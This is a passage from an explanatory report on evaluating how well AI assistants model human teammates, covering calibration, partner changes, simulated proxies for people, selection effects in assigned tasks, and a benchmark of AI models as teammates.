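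Even a correct program will misjudge particular people in a predictable direction, toward its starting estimate. According to *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior. If the assistant starts at 70% and gives this the weight of ten parts, then after ten real parts its estimate will average 60% for Ben, whose true rate is 50%, and 80% for Ana, whose true rate is 90%. If the prior is right, workers with an estimate of 60% will still succeed on about 60% of their parts, because some are better than that and some are worse. The developer should also check that individual errors shrink as records grow. After 90 parts, the estimate for Ben should average 52%.

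### Changing the partner midway

A model that has learned about one person may be slow to adjust when someone else takes over or when the same person gets tired. To test this, a developer can swap the partner halfway through and count how many trials pass before the predictions are good again.

Suppose the assistant considers two types of worker, one like Ana and one like Ben. It watches Ana sort 50 parts, 45 of them correctly, which makes the odds about 100 million to one that she is the Ana type. Then Ben takes over, and nobody tells the assistant. If it keeps multiplying the odds by the new evidence, it will need to see about 36 of his parts, which takes roughly 42 minutes, before it considers the Ben type equally likely.

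*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses an algorithm called *fixed share* to avoid this delay. After each observation, the program redistributes a small part of its total confidence equally among all partner types, so no type ever becomes practically impossible. If the assistant redistributed 1% each time, it would need only about ten of Ben's parts.

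The researchers tested the algorithm in a modified version of Overcooked by replacing its partner, also a program, halfway through. A version without fixed share failed to recognize the new partner and earned less in the second half. In a study with 119 people, the full agent outscored two rivals, but the researchers didn't swap the human partner during a game. The agent tracked strategies rather than speed or ability, so a similar test for those remains to be done.

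### Comparing decisions

Some errors in a partner model don't affect which plan the assistant chooses. If the assistant thought Ben took 60 seconds to sort a part, when he actually takes 70, it would still choose the quickest plan, in which Ana does all ten sorting jobs and one of the ten inspections.

A developer can measure what the model is worth by comparing three plans: one based on average times, one based on the model's estimates and one based on the true times. With averages, the assistant would give Ana and Ben five parts of each kind. It would expect both to finish in about 513 seconds, but Ben would take 600. With the true times, the work takes 450 seconds. If the model's estimates led the assistant to have Ana do all the sorting and Ben all the inspecting, the work would take 500 seconds. The model would have achieved

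(600 − 500) / (600 − 450)

or two-thirds of the possible gain. In a simulation, the developer knows the true times. With real people, a long record that the model has not seen can take their place.

The comparison should include mistakes as well as time. It should also cover decisions with different consequences, since an error in the model that doesn't affect a schedule might still cause the assistant to leave Ben without help.

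### Programs that stand in for people

Many researchers test agents with simulated partners in place of people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that they rarely check whether the agents rank the same way with people. The paper's own check is planned but not yet done. In it, 100 participants will play alone and with four kinds of agent, and the analysis will compare the agents against each person's own baseline.

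A proxy can resemble people overall and still lack some of their abilities. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) studied this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from others. The researchers used the hints and the visible cards to calculate how often each play should fail if players took every hint literally. Experienced players fail much less often because they share conventions about what hints imply.

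The researchers trained a program to copy human play from 1,700 games. It learned the most common convention, which is to play a card right after a hint about its color. But people also use hints about one card to convey something about another. After such indirect hints, people's plays failed 41 to 61 percentage points less often than the odds based on the hints' literal meaning, while the copy showed no clear advantage over those odds. When the copy played its newest card without a hint about that card, it failed 32 points more often than the odds, while people failed 49 points less often. A copy of an AI player, trained the same way, kept the original's pattern, so the method doesn't fail in general, but it seems to lose patterns that are rare and specifically human.

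This makes some common checks on proxies less reassuring. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tested its Hanabi proxies by pairing them with programs that only imitated human games. Good scores showed that the proxies had kept the imitators' conventions, but the test could not detect what the imitators had failed to learn from people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* provides a better standard of comparison for simulated customers, because three separate groups of people did the same 165 tasks. By an ECE-style measure, the agent's success rates with different groups of people differed by 8.1 points on average. Its success rate with GPT-4o as the simulated customer differed from its rate with people by only slightly more, 9.6 points. But on a scale where 100 means identical to people, GPT-4o's communication style scored 31.5, while people compared with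 one another scored 87.4. A simulated customer that predicts overall success well enough may therefore be a poor test of whether an assistant understands what its user says.

The way researchers choose test tasks can exaggerate a proxy's errors. Seshadri and colleagues found that on tasks where the shopping assistant had failed all five runs with a simulated customer, it succeeded with real customers 30.8% of the time. But an assistant with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time. So the assistant's true success rate with the simulated customer was probably above zero on some of these tasks. Running the simulation again on the chosen tasks would separate this selection effect from a real difference between simulated and real customers.

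### Tasks that nobody assigned

An assistant can look well calibrated because it never tests its worst predictions. Suppose it correctly gives Ben an 80% chance of succeeding on easy parts but wrongly gives him a 20% chance on difficult ones, where his true chance is 50%. If it sends all the difficult parts to Ana, Ben's record will contain only easy parts, and the assistant will seem well calibrated.

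Good predictions about the easy parts are also weak evidence that predictions about the rest will be good. Ren and colleagues asked models to predict various characteristics of the same people or cases, and found that a model's performance on one characteristic was a poor guide to its performance on another. The dataset a characteristic came from explained only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's performance. This rose to 53% after the researchers adjusted for how predictable each characteristic was, so models are better at some subjects than others. But a developer who has checked an assistant's predictions about sorting still has to check its predictions about inspection.

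The most direct solution is to assign a few of the withheld tasks at random. If the assistant withholds 400 difficult parts a week and gives Ben 5% of them, the developer gets 20 trials a week. After four weeks, the standard error is about 5 points, which is small enough to reveal a 30-point error in the model's estimate. The selection has to be random because the easiest withheld parts would not represent the rest. When combining these results with Ben's ordinary work, the developer should count each randomly assigned part 20 times, since it represents 20 withheld parts. An inspector can catch Ben's mistakes on these parts. For work where a mistake could injure someone, a simulator or a supervised test is safer.

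A record can also be missing a partner's slowest times. If the assistant passes a part to Ana whenever Ben has had it for two minutes, his record will contain no time above 120 seconds. A correct model would predict that 9% of his times are longer than that, so it would look too pessimistic compared with the record. The developer should record those parts as taking "more than 120 seconds" instead of deleting them.

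### Testing AI models as teammates

A calibrated partner model doesn't guarantee good teamwork, because the AI also has to act well on what it knows. Team scores alone can't show whether the partner model or the AI's use of it has failed. For example, *OvercookedV2* found that agents in the original Overcooked often do badly with strangers because they meet unfamiliar situations.

The *Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark* separates an AI's ability to do a task from its ability to do it with others. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) run each of the benchmark's 240 tasks in three versions. The model first works alone with all the information, then in a team where everyone behaves well. In the third version, which is the test, a teammate causes a problem, such as withholding a key fact, becoming upset or pushing for an unsafe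 shortcut. A model's score includes only the tasks it solved alone, so a failure is unlikely to mean the task was too hard.

The researchers tested 18 models. Gemini 4 Argon did best, scoring 76.6 out of 100 at its default setting and 82.2 with more reasoning. Scores were 20 to 47 points lower when a teammate caused a problem than with the normal team. The tasks closest to partner modeling require the AI to notice an unspoken need, such as when a colleague is struggling. Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models passed 73% of these. In an earlier round, three closed models took the initiative in 92% of runs on a quiet day but only 72% on a busy one, which suggests that an assistant's workload can affect how well it watches its partner.

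All the teammates are simulated. The one who causes the problem follows a script of fixed lines, and the next line depends on how language models classify the tested AI's last message. The others are language models. The script gives every AI the same test, but a scripted colleague doesn't get faster with practice or make more mistakes when rushed. The benchmark also can't measure calibration, because it doesn't ask models to predict whether a teammate will succeed or how long they will take.

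The three-version design could work for partner models with some changes. Ana and Ben would first sort alone, so the developer could measure their speed and success rate without the assistant's influence. They would then work with the assistant on an ordinary day, and finally on a day when something changed, such as a new kind of part or a double shift. The assistant would predict each person's times and successes before every session. If Ben sorted 50% of parts correctly alone but only 40% with the assistant, the assistant might be hurrying him, and a model based on his solo work would overestimate his success rate in their joint work by 10 percentage points.
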